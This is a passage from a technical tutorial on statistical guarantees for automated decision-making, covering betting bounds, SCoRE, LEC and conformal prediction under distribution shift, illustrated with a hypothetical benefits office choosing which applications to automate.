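Betting bounds use an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that the error rate is at least 2%. The gambler's wealth grows with each correct decision and shrinks with each error. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 10 times its starting value is at most 10%. If the wealth reaches that level, the office can reject the claim at a delta of 10%. In the version that Zhou and Wang tested, wealth grows by at most 2% per correct decision, so the office needs at least 117 cases, even if every decision is correct.

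Betting bounds are not provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson for losses that are either 0 or 1, although Basu says they are. Basu's version limits the stakes further, so it needs at least 232 cases even when there are no errors. Clopper–Pearson was also the tightest on average in Zhou and Wang's simulation. With 200 cases, a true error rate of 10% and a delta of 5%, the average upper bound was 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson, 15.6% for betting and 18.7% for Hoeffding.

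The betting bound is more useful for losses such as monetary ones, where Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply. Bates and colleagues found it the best overall choice for losses with a known maximum, although another bound was often tighter when every loss was either 0 or 1.

The choice of bound can decide whether an office automates anything. Zhou and Wang also simulated a model that was wrong on 10% of all cases, with 200 calibration cases, a 10% limit on selective risk and a delta of 10%. Clopper–Pearson allowed an average automation rate of 55%, betting 49% and Hoeffding zero. (Thresholds chosen without any bound automated 98% of cases and broke the limit in 9% of trials, but with a 5% limit they broke it in 49%.)

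Even with the exact bound, the benefits office's threshold has only about a one-in-five chance of passing the test, although its true selective risk of 1.76% meets the 2% limit. The office can expect about 15 errors among 844 automated calibration cases, but the test allows at most 11. For an 80% chance of passing, the office would need about 17,000 calibration cases. It could instead choose a more cautious threshold with a risk further below the limit.

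### SCoRE and its e-values

The bounds above assume independent cases, but SCoRE, Bai and Jin's method, needs only exchangeable ones. It also works for losses of any size up to a known maximum, which they rescale to 1. However, its bound holds only on average over calibration sets and new cases, not with probability 1 − delta, so it doesn't certify any particular threshold.

SCoRE gives each new case an e-value, a nonnegative number E for which the expected value of L × E is at most 1, where L is the case's unknown loss. A high e-value is evidence that the loss is small. To keep marginal risk below alpha, the office automates a case if its e-value is at least 1/alpha, or 50 for a 2% limit. The bound holds because alpha × E is at least 1 for every automated case, so the loss is at most alpha × L × E. Referred cases add no loss, so the expected loss across all cases, automated or referred,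 is at most alpha.

For right-or-wrong decisions, a case's e-value is 0 if its score is above a certain cutoff. Otherwise it is (n + 1)/(k + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases and k is the number of errors among those scoring at or below the cutoff. With 999 calibration cases and 19 such errors, the e-value is 1,000/20, or 50. For marginal risk, SCoRE therefore makes the same decisions as conformal risk control, which also allows 19 errors.

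SCoRE's selective version works on a batch of new cases. Bai and Jin define selective deployment risk as the total loss on a batch's automated cases divided by their number, averaged over batches. Suppose the office receives 100 applications, and 80 of them score at or below a cutoff. If 15 calibration errors also score at or below that cutoff, each of the 80 applications has an e-value of 1,000/16, or 62.5. To automate 80 cases out of 100 at a 2% limit, SCoRE requires each to have an e-value of at least 100/(0.02 × 80), which is also 62.5, so all 80 pass. Based on the calibration set, the estimate is at most 1.6 errors per 100 applications, which is 2% of the 80 automated cases. SCoRE looks for the largest group of cases that passes this test.

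The cutoff depends on the other applications in the batch, so the office might automate an application in one batch and refer it in another. An optional step divides the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1. This lets the model decide more cases without breaking the guarantee, but the office might find the randomness hard to explain to an applicant.

A batch with no automated cases counts as zero risk, so the average can understate the error rate among automated decisions. If the office automates nothing in nine batches out of ten and gets 20% of its automated decisions wrong in the tenth, its selective deployment risk is only 2%. With a batch of one, the measure equals marginal risk, and for large batches it approaches the selective risk defined earlier.

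Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on three kinds of data, repeating each experiment 100 times.

- **Drug discovery.** From a dataset of 906 compounds, SCoRE selected candidates for further work. The loss was a measure of how hard a compound is to make, counted only if the compound turned out to be inactive. With a limit of 1 on that scale, the average loss among selected compounds stayed below 1. This test used a weighted version of the method because Bai and Jin had changed the mix of compounds on purpose.
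- **Health prediction.** The data were 10,000 intensive-care stays, of which about 1,000 served for calibration and 1,000 for testing. SCoRE chose which predicted lengths of stay to trust, and the loss was the squared error of the prediction.
- **Language models.** A model wrote reports on chest X-rays, and the loss was a weighted count of findings it missed or wrongly included, out of 14 possible ones. There were 600 reports in all, with 100 for calibration and 200 for testing.

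In all three, both kinds of average risk stayed close to or below their limits. In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and batches of 100, SCoRE accepted the model's predictions far more often than methods based on Hoeffding's inequality and a similar bound. The comparison somewhat favors SCoRE, because those methods are designed to keep risk within the limit with high probability, while SCoRE is designed to do so only on average.

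### Two related methods

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* first accepts at least a chosen share of cases, then builds prediction sets that limit the average loss among the accepted cases. If the office chooses the acceptance threshold from the calibration cases alone, it treats the new case differently from the rest, and the accepted cases may no longer be exchangeable. The paper's exact version therefore includes the new case when it computes the threshold, and repeats the calculation for every new case. A faster version reuses one threshold, and its guarantee holds with high probability.

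If 844 calibration cases are accepted and the limit is 2%, ordinary conformal risk control allows 15 prediction sets that miss the correct outcome. The paper's formula rounds up and allows 16, which raises the proven limit to 2.01%. A more important difference for the benefits office is that an accepted application can still have two outcomes in its set, and then a person has to choose between them.

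LEC, a method from Wang and colleagues, controls the error rate of single answers. It accepts answers above a confidence threshold, and picks the lowest threshold at which the number of errors among accepted calibration cases is at least one below the error limit times the number accepted. With 844 accepted cases and a 2% limit, that allows 15 errors. In tests on trivia questions with a 5% limit, LEC accepted 72% of one language model's correct answers, compared with 62% using a Clopper–Pearson bound. Hoeffding's bound gave no usable threshold.

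Wang and colleagues also let a second model try the cases that the first is unsure about. On multiple-choice questions with a 5% error limit, this raised the share answered from 20% to 34%. The two thresholds must be calibrated together, because the combined error rate could exceed the limit when each model was calibrated separately.

Contrary to LEC's theorem, exchangeability alone does not guarantee that an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most alpha. Suppose alpha is 50%, there are two calibration cases, and the model is wrong 90% of the time, with confidence unrelated to its errors. LEC's rule then automates only if both calibration answers are correct, which happens 1% of the time. The model still gets 90% of the automated cases wrong.

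The proof fails because it treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, even though only the calibration cases set the threshold. Conformal risk control avoids this problem by using a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious, but LEC's loss can increase. The flaw should have little practical effect when the calibration set is large and one case hardly moves the threshold. Over 500 random splits of the multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues measured an average error of 4.97% for one model against a 5% limit. This is good evidence that the limit holds on that dataset, but it doesn't guarantee the same result on others.

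The next table compares the methods for the benefits office, with a 2% limit on selective risk. It shows how many errors each method allows if 844 of the 999 calibration cases fall within the threshold. The number for SCoRE also depends on the same share of a large new batch falling within the threshold.

| Method | Errors allowed | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | The calibration cases only |
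| LEC | 15 | Average error of accepted answers, but the proof fails |
| SCoRE | 15 | Average over batches and calibration sets |
| Clopper–Pearson, one preset threshold | 11 | The chosen threshold, with 90% probability |
| Clopper–Pearson, delta divided among 999 thresholds | 3 | The chosen threshold, with 90% probability |
| Hoeffding, one preset threshold | Fails even with none | The chosen threshold, with 90% probability |

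Fixed-sequence testing also allows 11 errors at this threshold, provided that every earlier threshold in the sequence has passed.

### One case, one group and one month

None of these methods limits the probability of error for an individual applicant. Suppose the office makes 80 errors on its 8,000 clearest applications and 68.5 on the next 450. The total is still 148.5 errors in 8,450 decisions, or 1.76%, which meets the office's 2% limit. But 15% of the last 450 decisions are wrong, and many of those 450 applicants would have been better served by a referral. Under Chow's rule, the office would refer them, but only if the model's probabilities were accurate enough to identify them.

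The overall error limit can also hold while some groups exceed it. With a 2% limit, the office's routine applications produce 66.5 fewer errors than the limit allows, which more than offsets the 14 excess errors among self-employed applicants and the 32 among cross-border applicants.

The office could seek a separate certificate for cross-border cases, but only about 40 of its 999 calibration cases would be automated cross-border applications, well short of the 114 needed even with no errors. At the current threshold, it would need about 2,850 calibration cases to get 114 such applications, and with a true error rate of 10% the group would almost certainly fail. The office would have to set a stricter threshold for this group and collect still more cases.

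A certificate bounds the long-run error rate at a threshold, but the rate in a particular month can still exceed that bound. If errors are independent and the true selective risk is 1.76%, the office's error rate will exceed 2% in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years, even if nothing has changed.

A delta of 10% limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads the office to certify too risky a threshold, not the share of months that will be bad. If the office certifies a threshold with a true risk of 2.5%, the risk will be 2.5% every month until the office recalibrates. SCoRE's average has a similar weakness if the office uses the same calibration cases for every batch.

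## How much a guarantee can lose when new cases differ from old ones

The certificates so far assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If they don't, an office can still work out how large its error could become, as long as it can quantify the difference between the two distributions.

A common measure of the difference between the source and target distributions is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. An event is any yes-or-no property of a case, such as "the applicant is self-employed" or "the model decides this case wrongly". The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

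For a list of categories, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. Suppose the benefits office's mix changes from 70% routine, 20% self-employed and 10% cross-border applications to 50%, 25% and 25%. The changes are 20, 5 and 15 points, so the distance is half of 40 points, or 0.2. In every 100 applications, replacing 20 routine ones with 5 self-employed and 15 cross-border ones would turn the old mix into the new one.

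This calculation uses only the three types. If the applications within each type are otherwise like the old ones, the distance between the full distributions is also 0.2. If they aren't, the distance may be larger, and the office may need correct outcomes for new cases to tell whether it is.

### From distance to error

If the source and target differ by epsilon, the probability of any event can rise by at most epsilon. One such event is the prediction set missing the correct outcome, so if the office keeps its threshold fixed and the distance is 0.2, coverage of 90% can fall to 70% but no lower. Marginal risk is also the probability of an event, so at the same distance it can rise from 1.49% to at most 21.49%.

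Selective risk is a ratio, so the worst case takes more work to find. In the source, 83.0% of applications get a correct automated decision, 1.5% get a wrong one and 15.5% go to people. An imaginary opponent may move 20% of the probability between these three groups and wants the highest possible selective risk. If r is the current selective risk and a is the automation rate, moving a small amount of probability x has these effects:

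- From correct to wrong automated decisions, it raises selective risk by x/a.
- From referrals to wrong automated decisions, it raises selective risk by about (1 − r) × x/a, because the denominator grows too.
- From correct automated decisions to referrals, it raises selective risk by only about r × x/a.

The opponent therefore does best by turning correct automated decisions into wrong ones until it has used up the whole allowance. Selective risk then rises by epsilon divided by the automation rate. For the office, the rise is 0.2/0.845, or 23.7 percentage points, which brings selective risk to 25.4%. At an automation rate of 40%, the same distance would allow a rise of 50 points.

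The office can tighten this bound without learning any correct outcomes, because it can see its own automation rate. The rate falls to 75% under the new mix, which uses up 9.5 of the opponent's 20 points. At most, the remaining 10.5 points all become errors, so selective risk is at most (1.485 + 10.5)/75, or about 16%.

A limit on the density ratio helps much more. Cross-border applications have become 2.5 times as common, self-employed ones 1.25 times and routine ones 0.71 times. If no kind of case is more than 2.5 times as common as before, no event can be more than 2.5 times as probable. Wrong automated decisions can then make up at most 3.7% of all applications, so at an automation rate of 75% the selective risk is at most 5.0%.

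| What the office knows | Lowest possible coverage | Highest possible selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of 0.2 | 70% | 25.4% |
| Distance of 0.2 and new automation rate of 75% | 70% | 16.0% |
| Density ratio of at most 2.5 and new automation rate of 75% | 75% | 5.0% |

The true selective risk, derived in the next section, is lower than all three limits. The density ratio is most useful for rare errors because it multiplies their probability, whereas the distance adds 20 points whether an error is common or rare.

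These figures use the true error rates in the source. An office with only a certificate of 2% selective risk would get a limit of 5.6% instead of 5.0%, with the same delta. The ratio of 2.5 also comes from the mix of types alone. If the new cross-border applicants send documents that the model reads badly, or if the rules change, the real ratio could be much higher for the cases the model gets wrong.

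### When the calibration cases also differ from each other

If an office collects its calibration set over a year, the January cases may differ from the December ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on how much coverage can be lost in this situation, without assuming anything about how the cases depend on one another.

The office gives each calibration case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases it considers closer to the new one. The new case has weight 1 and counts as if its score were infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cases up to that score carry at least 1 − alpha of the total weight. Let Z be the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. Writing d for total variation distance, the bound is

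coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − Σ w_i × d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ w_i).

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds for any weights. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary conformal prediction.

The proof has three steps.

1. In any list of scores, the cases above the weighted threshold carry at most alpha of the total weight.
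2. Pick a case at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and swap it with the new case. If the prediction set misses the correct outcome, the new case is still above the threshold in its new position.
3. If swaps made no difference, step 1 would limit the probability of this to alpha. Because they can make a difference, each case adds at most its share of the weight times the distance its swap creates.

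The same argument applies to scores instead of whole cases, so a change in the files that does not affect the distribution of scores does not reduce coverage.

If the cases are independent, swapping two of them creates a distance of at most 2 × epsilon − epsilon², where epsilon is the distance between the two cases' distributions. If all 999 calibration cases come from the office's old mix, this limit is 0.36 and the bound guarantees coverage of only 54%. The simpler argument above gave 70%, so the new bound doesn't help when the distribution changes only once, between source and target.

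The bound is more useful for gradual drift. Suppose each calibration case is 0.0001 further from the new case than the one after it, so that the oldest of 999 is at a distance of about 0.1. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of up to 10 points. If the weights shrink by 1% with each step into the past, it allows up to 2 points, but the threshold becomes more variable because the weighted cases are worth only about 200 equally weighted ones. After an abrupt change, the bound with these shrinking weights allows a loss of up to 37 points once the office has 100 calibration cases from after the change, and up to 5 points once it has 300.

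The office can't turn the bound into a certificate because it would need to know the distances, which it can't observe. It must also fix the weights in advance, without using the calibration data. Barber and colleagues argue that rough knowledge, such as that drift is gradual, is enough to choose sensible weights. That helps the office set a threshold, but it doesn't give the office a number to report to an auditor. The bound also applies to coverage, so a limit on selective risk needs a separate argument.

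Experiments by Barber and colleagues, all with a 90% target, suggest that weights help. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage. Giving older data less weight raised coverage to 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. Shuffling the same data into random order raised the ordinary method's coverage to 89.9%, which suggests that drift caused the shortfall. Weights also helped in a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election that used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the rest, but coverage stayed well below the target. Giving more weight to counties with similar populations in 2016 raised it from 74.3% to 82.0%.

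### Protecting against every shift up to a chosen size

An office can also use robust calibration, which means choosing a distance from the source in advance and setting a threshold that works for every target within it. If the density ratio is at most 2.5, the office can keep misses to at most 10% in the target by aiming for 4% in the source. It then uses the 960th smallest of its 999 scores as the threshold instead of the 900th.

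Total variation distance is a poor basis for protecting coverage. To protect 90% coverage against a distance of 0.2, the office would have to aim for 110%, so every prediction set would need to contain every possible outcome. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses distances that grow quickly when some kind of case becomes many times more common. One is the chi-squared distance, the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the source distribution, which is 0.295 for the office's change of mix.

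They show that the worst-case threshold is a higher percentile of the scores, whatever their distribution. For a chi-squared distance of rho and a 90% target, the percentile level b solves b − √(rho × b × (1 − b)) = 0.9. If rho is 0.295, b is 97.9%, so the office would use the 979th score. This is stricter than the 960th because the same distance also allows a very rare kind of case to become far more than 2.5 times as common.

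A higher threshold makes prediction sets larger, so probably fewer would contain a single outcome. To keep marginal risk within 2% after a shift with a density ratio of up to 2.5, the office must aim for 0.8% now. With conformal risk control, it could then allow 7 errors on its 999 calibration cases instead of 19. One crude way to reach 0.8% is to automate only routine applications, which would cut the automation rate from 84.5% to 66.5%.

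The guarantee holds only if the true shift is within the chosen distance, and no one can tell from old data how far future cases will move. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the calibration data for the sizeable group with the worst coverage and choosing a distance large enough to maintain coverage for that group. They call this approach heuristic. It would suit the benefits office, where cross-border cases are an obvious weak spot, but it can't account for kinds of case the office has never seen.

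Cauchois and colleagues tested robust calibration on new test images for two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had gathered by closely following the original procedures. Even so, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 88% on CIFAR-10 against a target of 95%, and 80% on ImageNet against a target of 90%. Robust calibration raised coverage on both, and Cauchois and colleagues describe its sets as not substantially larger. On nine other datasets, where they shifted the inputs artificially and fixed the distance in advance, it often, but not always, restored coverage.

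### Eight tasks in the same pandemic

The bounds limit how much coverage a guarantee can lose, but they don't predict the actual loss. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compares eight tasks over the same period of the COVID-19 pandemic. In each task, a model filled in one field of a sales record, such as the payment terms. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, used half of the records from February to July 2020 to calibrate them for 90% coverage, and tested them on later records. The table gives averages over 50 training runs. "Coverage before" is the coverage on the other half of the February–July records, and the loss is measured from that figure rather than from the 90% target.

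| Field to predict | Possible outcomes | Top feature's share | Coverage before | Coverage after | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54.2% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 50.7% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 47.3% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 48.8% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 28.9% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
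| Plant | 35 | 23.9% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 23.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 25 | 42.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Small samples can't explain the losses, since every task had more than 35,000 calibration cases. When Lee repeated the design on 2018 and 2019 data, no task lost more than 2 points.

Three standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the loss, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19. The alarms from one of them, the population stability index, are weak evidence because Lee set its threshold at 0.002 instead of the usual 0.1. Another, a classifier, told old inputs from new ones with over 99.9% accuracy. That implies a total variation distance close to 1, at which the bounds above permit any loss. But a large distance doesn't force a loss. Five of the tasks had the same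 measured change in their inputs, and they include both the largest loss and the smallest.

Lee proposes a warning sign that an office could compute before deployment. A method called SHAP divides each prediction among the model's inputs, or features, and the measure is the most important feature's share of the total. Lee expects a model that relies heavily on one feature to fail badly if that feature changes. The rank correlation between this share and the loss was 0.83 across the eight tasks, and 0.85 when Lee added eight datasets from other fields.

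This is promising, but there are several reasons for caution:

- With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from 0.30 to 1.00. Tasks with more possible outcomes also lost more coverage, and within these eight the two explanations are hard to separate.
- Lee chose the warning level of 40% using the same eight tasks. It gives a false alarm for the sales office, and it missed one of the two added datasets that lost more than 15 points. Four of the eight added datasets had no real shift.
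- The measure worked for LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, but the correlation was only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for a neural network.
- Results varied widely between training runs. Shipping point lost 18.5 points on average, but its median loss was 1.2.

The loss also depended heavily on the model. In one run with CatBoost, a similar method, the loss was 1.1 points instead of 71.6 for shipping condition, but 61.8 instead of 18.5 for shipping point.

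On the three worst tasks, the models became more confident after the shift. Lee interprets these failures as confident mistakes, in which case an office with a confidence threshold would automate more cases just as the model failed. But Lee also reports that accuracy rose on all three tasks, and part of the coverage loss may come from correct answers given with high confidence. The score in this study includes the probability of the outcome itself, so a correct answer with 98% confidence scores 0.98 and can fall outside the prediction set. The set may then be empty, and an office would refer the case. The study is therefore strong evidence that coverage can collapse, but it doesn't show how many automated decisions would have been wrong.

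### A benchmark with three degrees of shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven engineering datasets while varying the severity of the shift. The models predict numbers, such as the strength of concrete, and each method gives an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

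Under the soft shift, the new cases are weighted towards one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlap with the old ones. Under the hard shift, the new cases in five datasets fall entirely outside the old range, for example concrete older than any in the training data. Of the other two datasets, one tests on an engine fault absent from the training data and the other on an air-quality sensor's first winter.

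Of the twelve methods, only weighted conformal prediction can abstain. It reweights the calibration cases by an estimated density ratio. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Shift | Coverage, split conformal | Coverage, range of the 11 methods | Coverage, weighted conformal (answered cases) | Abstentions, weighted conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 81–96% | 96% | 5% |
| Soft | 89% | 81–94% | 95% | 22% |
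| Hard | 48% | 40–75% | 88% | 85% |

Without a shift, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under the soft shift, average coverage looked tolerable, but for most methods coverage in the worst subgroup was another 5 to 10 points lower. Under the hard shift, the 11 methods averaged 46% coverage on the five datasets where the new cases fell outside the range of the old ones, and 81% on the other two.

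In the energy dataset, the test buildings had more glass than any in training, and heating demand rises with glass area. Models built from decision trees kept predicting the demand they had learned for the training buildings with the most glass. Their intervals covered 2–4% of the test buildings, with or without conformal calibration. Calibration didn't help because it had measured the models' errors on buildings within the training range, where the predictions were still good.

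Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 98% of cases in the five datasets outside the old range, which is the right response when the calibration data contain nothing similar. But it answered 3% of the new concrete cases and covered only 67% of those. It covered 97% of the cases it answered in the engine data and 95% in the sensor data, but no guarantee applies there because the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

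Choosing settings on old data didn't help with the hard shift. Improvements on old validation data had a rank correlation of 0.40 with improvements under the soft shift, but only 0.04 with improvements under the hard shift.

The way an office splits its data can break exchangeability even without a shift. When Lawal and colleagues put measurements from the same engine in both the training and calibration sets, conformal methods lost 2 to 6 percentage points of coverage on new engines. A benefits office could make the same mistake by splitting one household's repeated claims between the two sets.

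The benchmark is a limited guide to office work because it has no classification tasks, three of its datasets come from simulators, and only the air-quality data come from a real deployment over time. Its most useful warning sign was growth in the model's prediction error, which had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the coverage lost under the hard shift. An office can measure that growth only if it has the true outcomes for some of its new cases.

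## When the mix of known case types changes

The benefits office's move from a 70/20/10 mix to 50/25/25 is easy to measure because the office can count the applications of each type. If nothing changes within a type, the office can calculate its new error rate instead of only bounding it. The table applies each type's old automation rate and error rate to the new mix.

| Type of application | Received | Automated | Referred | Wrong automated decisions |
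|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 47.5 |
| Self-employed | 2,500 | 1,750 | 750 | 52.5 |
| Cross-border | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,500 (75%) | 2,500 | 200 (2.67%) |

The automation rate falls from 84.5% to 75%, and referrals rise from 1,550 to 2,500. Selective risk rises from 1.76% to 2.67%, above the 2% limit, although the model is no worse on any type of application. Marginal risk rises from 1.49% to exactly 2%, so an office that reported only that figure would still meet its limit.

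### Selective risk as a weighted average

Let q be a type's share of applications, a its automation rate and r its selective risk. Then

overall selective risk = Σ (q × a × r) / Σ (q × a).

This is the average of the types' error rates, weighted by how many automated decisions each type receives. Under the old mix, the weights are 79% for routine, 17% for self-employed and 5% for cross-border applications. Under the new mix, they are 63%, 23% and 13%. Cross-border applications became 2.5 times as common, but their share of automated decisions became 2.8 times as large because the total number of automated decisions fell. If the other two types keep their ratio of 7 to 2, the office exceeds its limit once cross-border cases make up more than about 15% of applications.

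The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the change in overall risk depends on how far the groups' shares move, how much their risks differ, and whether the shift is towards the riskier groups. A 90/5/5 mix is also at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the old mix, but it would lower the office's selective risk to 1.27%.

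Knowing the error rates by type also gives a much tighter bound. Wrong automated decisions make up 0.95% of routine applications, 2.1% of self-employed ones and 4% of cross-border ones. If nothing changes within each type, a distance of 0.2 can therefore change marginal risk by at most 0.2 × (4 − 0.95), or 0.61 percentage points. Without that condition, the same distance allowed a rise of 20 points.

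But the office has to estimate these rates from its 999 calibration cases, which include only about 40 automated cross-border applications, with about four errors among them. If it happened to see two errors, its estimate for the new mix would be 2.0% instead of 2.67%, and with six errors it would be 3.3%.

### Limits that survive any mix

If every type has a selective risk of at most 2%, so does every mix of those types, whatever their automation rates, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Conversely, if one type exceeds the limit, a caseload made up mostly of that type will too. The same argument applies to marginal risk and to coverage.

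Suppose the office sends all cross-border applications to people and raises the threshold for self-employed applicants, so that the model decides 60% of their applications with an error rate of 2%. The model would then decide 78.5% of all applications with a selective risk of 1.15% under the old mix, and 62.5% with a selective risk of 1.24% under the new one. The limits by type keep the model within the error limit after the shift, but they don't prevent referrals from rising from 2,150 to 3,750 a month.

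### A separate threshold for each type

Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group separately. With 699 routine, 200 self-employed and 100 cross-border calibration cases and a 90% target, the office would set the thresholds at the 630th, 181st and 91st lowest scores, respectively. Average coverage is then at least 90% within each type.

However, each threshold depends on fewer cases. The standard deviation of long-run coverage is about 3 percentage points for the cross-border threshold, compared with 0.95 for a threshold based on all the cases. This drawback is even greater for selective-risk certificates. If the office wants all three types to meet a 2% limit with 90% probability, it can give each type a third of delta. Each type then needs 169 automated calibration cases without an error, instead of the 114 that a single certificate requires.

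At the current thresholds, the office would need about 4,200 calibration cases to get 169 automated cross-border ones by random sampling. It would need only about 840 if it set the sample size for each type: 178 routine, 242 self-employed and 423 cross-border. The real number would be higher because the cross-border group also needs a stricter threshold.

Separate thresholds can raise or lower the automation rate. The office could automate more routine applications, because their 1% error rate is below the limit, but it would have to automate fewer cross-border ones. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), the net effect depends on the sizes of the groups, how far each group's error rate is from the limit, and how well the scores identify errors within each group.

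Protecting every group lowers the share of cases a system can answer, modestly in one set of experiments and sharply in another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) divides delta among the groups and reports no violations in 500 trials of its main experiments, with only a modest fall in the share of questions answered. Its guarantee holds in full when separate data are used for separate steps. Those experiments reused data, which weakens the bound by less than 1 percentage point on average but by up to 34 points on one small dataset. When Zhou and Wang applied the strictest group's threshold to every case, with only 200 calibration cases per group, their certified automation rate fell from 62% to 2%.

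### Reweighting the types

If the office knows its new mix, it can use a single threshold and reweight the calibration cases. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024, *Group-weighted conformal prediction*) weight each calibration case by q/n, where q is its type's share of the new caseload and n is the number of calibration cases of that type. The office then sets its threshold from the weighted scores, as it would under gradual drift, except that the new case gets no weight.

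For the 50/25/25 mix, each cross-border calibration case counts about 3.5 times as much as a routine one. Coverage under the new mix is at least 1 − alpha minus the largest weight of any single case. That weight is 0.25/100, so a 90% target gives the office at least 89.75% coverage, and a 90.25% target guarantees at least 90%.

The proof swaps the new case with a calibration case of the same type. The two are exchangeable, so the swap doesn't change any probabilities. It can move at most q/n of the weight from one score to another, and this movement accounts for the loss in coverage.

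Reweighting works well with many small groups. Suppose the office has 100 districts with equal shares of the caseload and ten calibration cases from each. Reweighting by district lowers coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a separate threshold for each district would have to be the highest of that district's ten scores. When there are few groups, a single small one can still reduce coverage substantially. In a simulation that Bhattacharyya and Barber designed as a worst case, with an 80% target, one group had a single calibration case and the others had 100 each, but coverage fell about as much as if every group had only one.

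Reweighting protects only average coverage under one mix, so cross-border applicants may still have much lower coverage than the rest. If the mix changes again, the office must recalculate the threshold, but it doesn't need any new correct outcomes. The weights here depend only on the type, which makes them easier to estimate than weights for individual cases, which can depend on everything in the file.

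### When cases change inside a type

Both methods assume that new applications of a given type are like the old ones. Suppose that cross-border applicants used to work mainly in one neighbouring country, and many now work in another whose payslips the model misreads. If the error rate among automated cross-border decisions doubles to 20%, the office's selective risk rises to 4%. The model might be just as confident as before, and the counts of received, automated and referred applications would then match the table above.

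*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate threshold for each correct outcome, again with a 90% target. When one model, which recognised human actions, was moved to a different dataset recorded with different sensors, coverage was 50.1% with a single threshold and 49.4% with separate thresholds. The worst-covered of the five actions had almost no coverage with either method.

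Results were better under milder shifts. On deliberately corrupted photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage for the worst class from 39% to 67%. Under a shift from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds raised it from 46% to 62%. However, average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%, and the prediction sets became almost three times as large.

The office can't tell whether the old thresholds still work from new files without correct outcomes. Han and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations in which the office would see the same files, but the correct outcomes differ, and so do the thresholds it needs. Any method that works in both must use larger sets than necessary in one of them. Knowing the correct outcomes for enough new cases solves the problem. For 60 classes, a 90% target and a delta of 5%, their method needs at least 74 such cases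 per class before it can give every class a usable threshold.

### When outcome frequencies change

A recession may change the share of eligible applicants rather than the mix of application types. If this is a pure label shift, the weighted-average argument applies again with outcomes in place of types.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applications deserve refusal. The model decides 600 of these and gets 78.5 wrong. It also decides 7,850 of the 9,000 that deserve a payment and gets 70 wrong, for a total of 148.5 errors in 8,450 decisions, a selective risk of 1.8%. If a recession halves the share that deserve refusal to 5%, selective risk falls to 1.3%. If an advertising campaign doubles the share to 20%, selective risk rises to 2.7%.

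Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct the threshold for such changes. They weight each calibration case by the density ratio of its correct outcome:

w(y) = share of outcome y in the target / share of outcome y in the source.

In the recession, a calibration case that deserved refusal gets a weight of 0.5, and one that deserved a payment gets 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. To test whether outcome y belongs in a new application's prediction set, the office gives that application the weight w(y) and sets the threshold from the weighted scores, as it would under gradual drift. The threshold can differ slightly between outcomes because w(y) depends on the outcome.

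Coverage in the target is then at least 1 − alpha, provided the weights are exactly right, the shift is a label shift, and every outcome in the target also occurs in the source. In a recession, it is doubtful that the shift is a label shift, because people who have just lost a job may be eligible for the same payment as earlier applicants but have quite different files.

### Estimating outcome frequencies without new outcomes

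The office doesn't know how many new applicants are eligible, but it can count the model's proposals, including those for applications that it refers. Suppose that on the calibration set the model proposes a payment for 95% of the applications that deserve one and for 10% of those that deserve refusal. Under label shift these rates stay the same. If e is the share of new applications that deserve a payment, the model should propose a payment for a share of

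0.95 × e + 0.10 × (1 − e).

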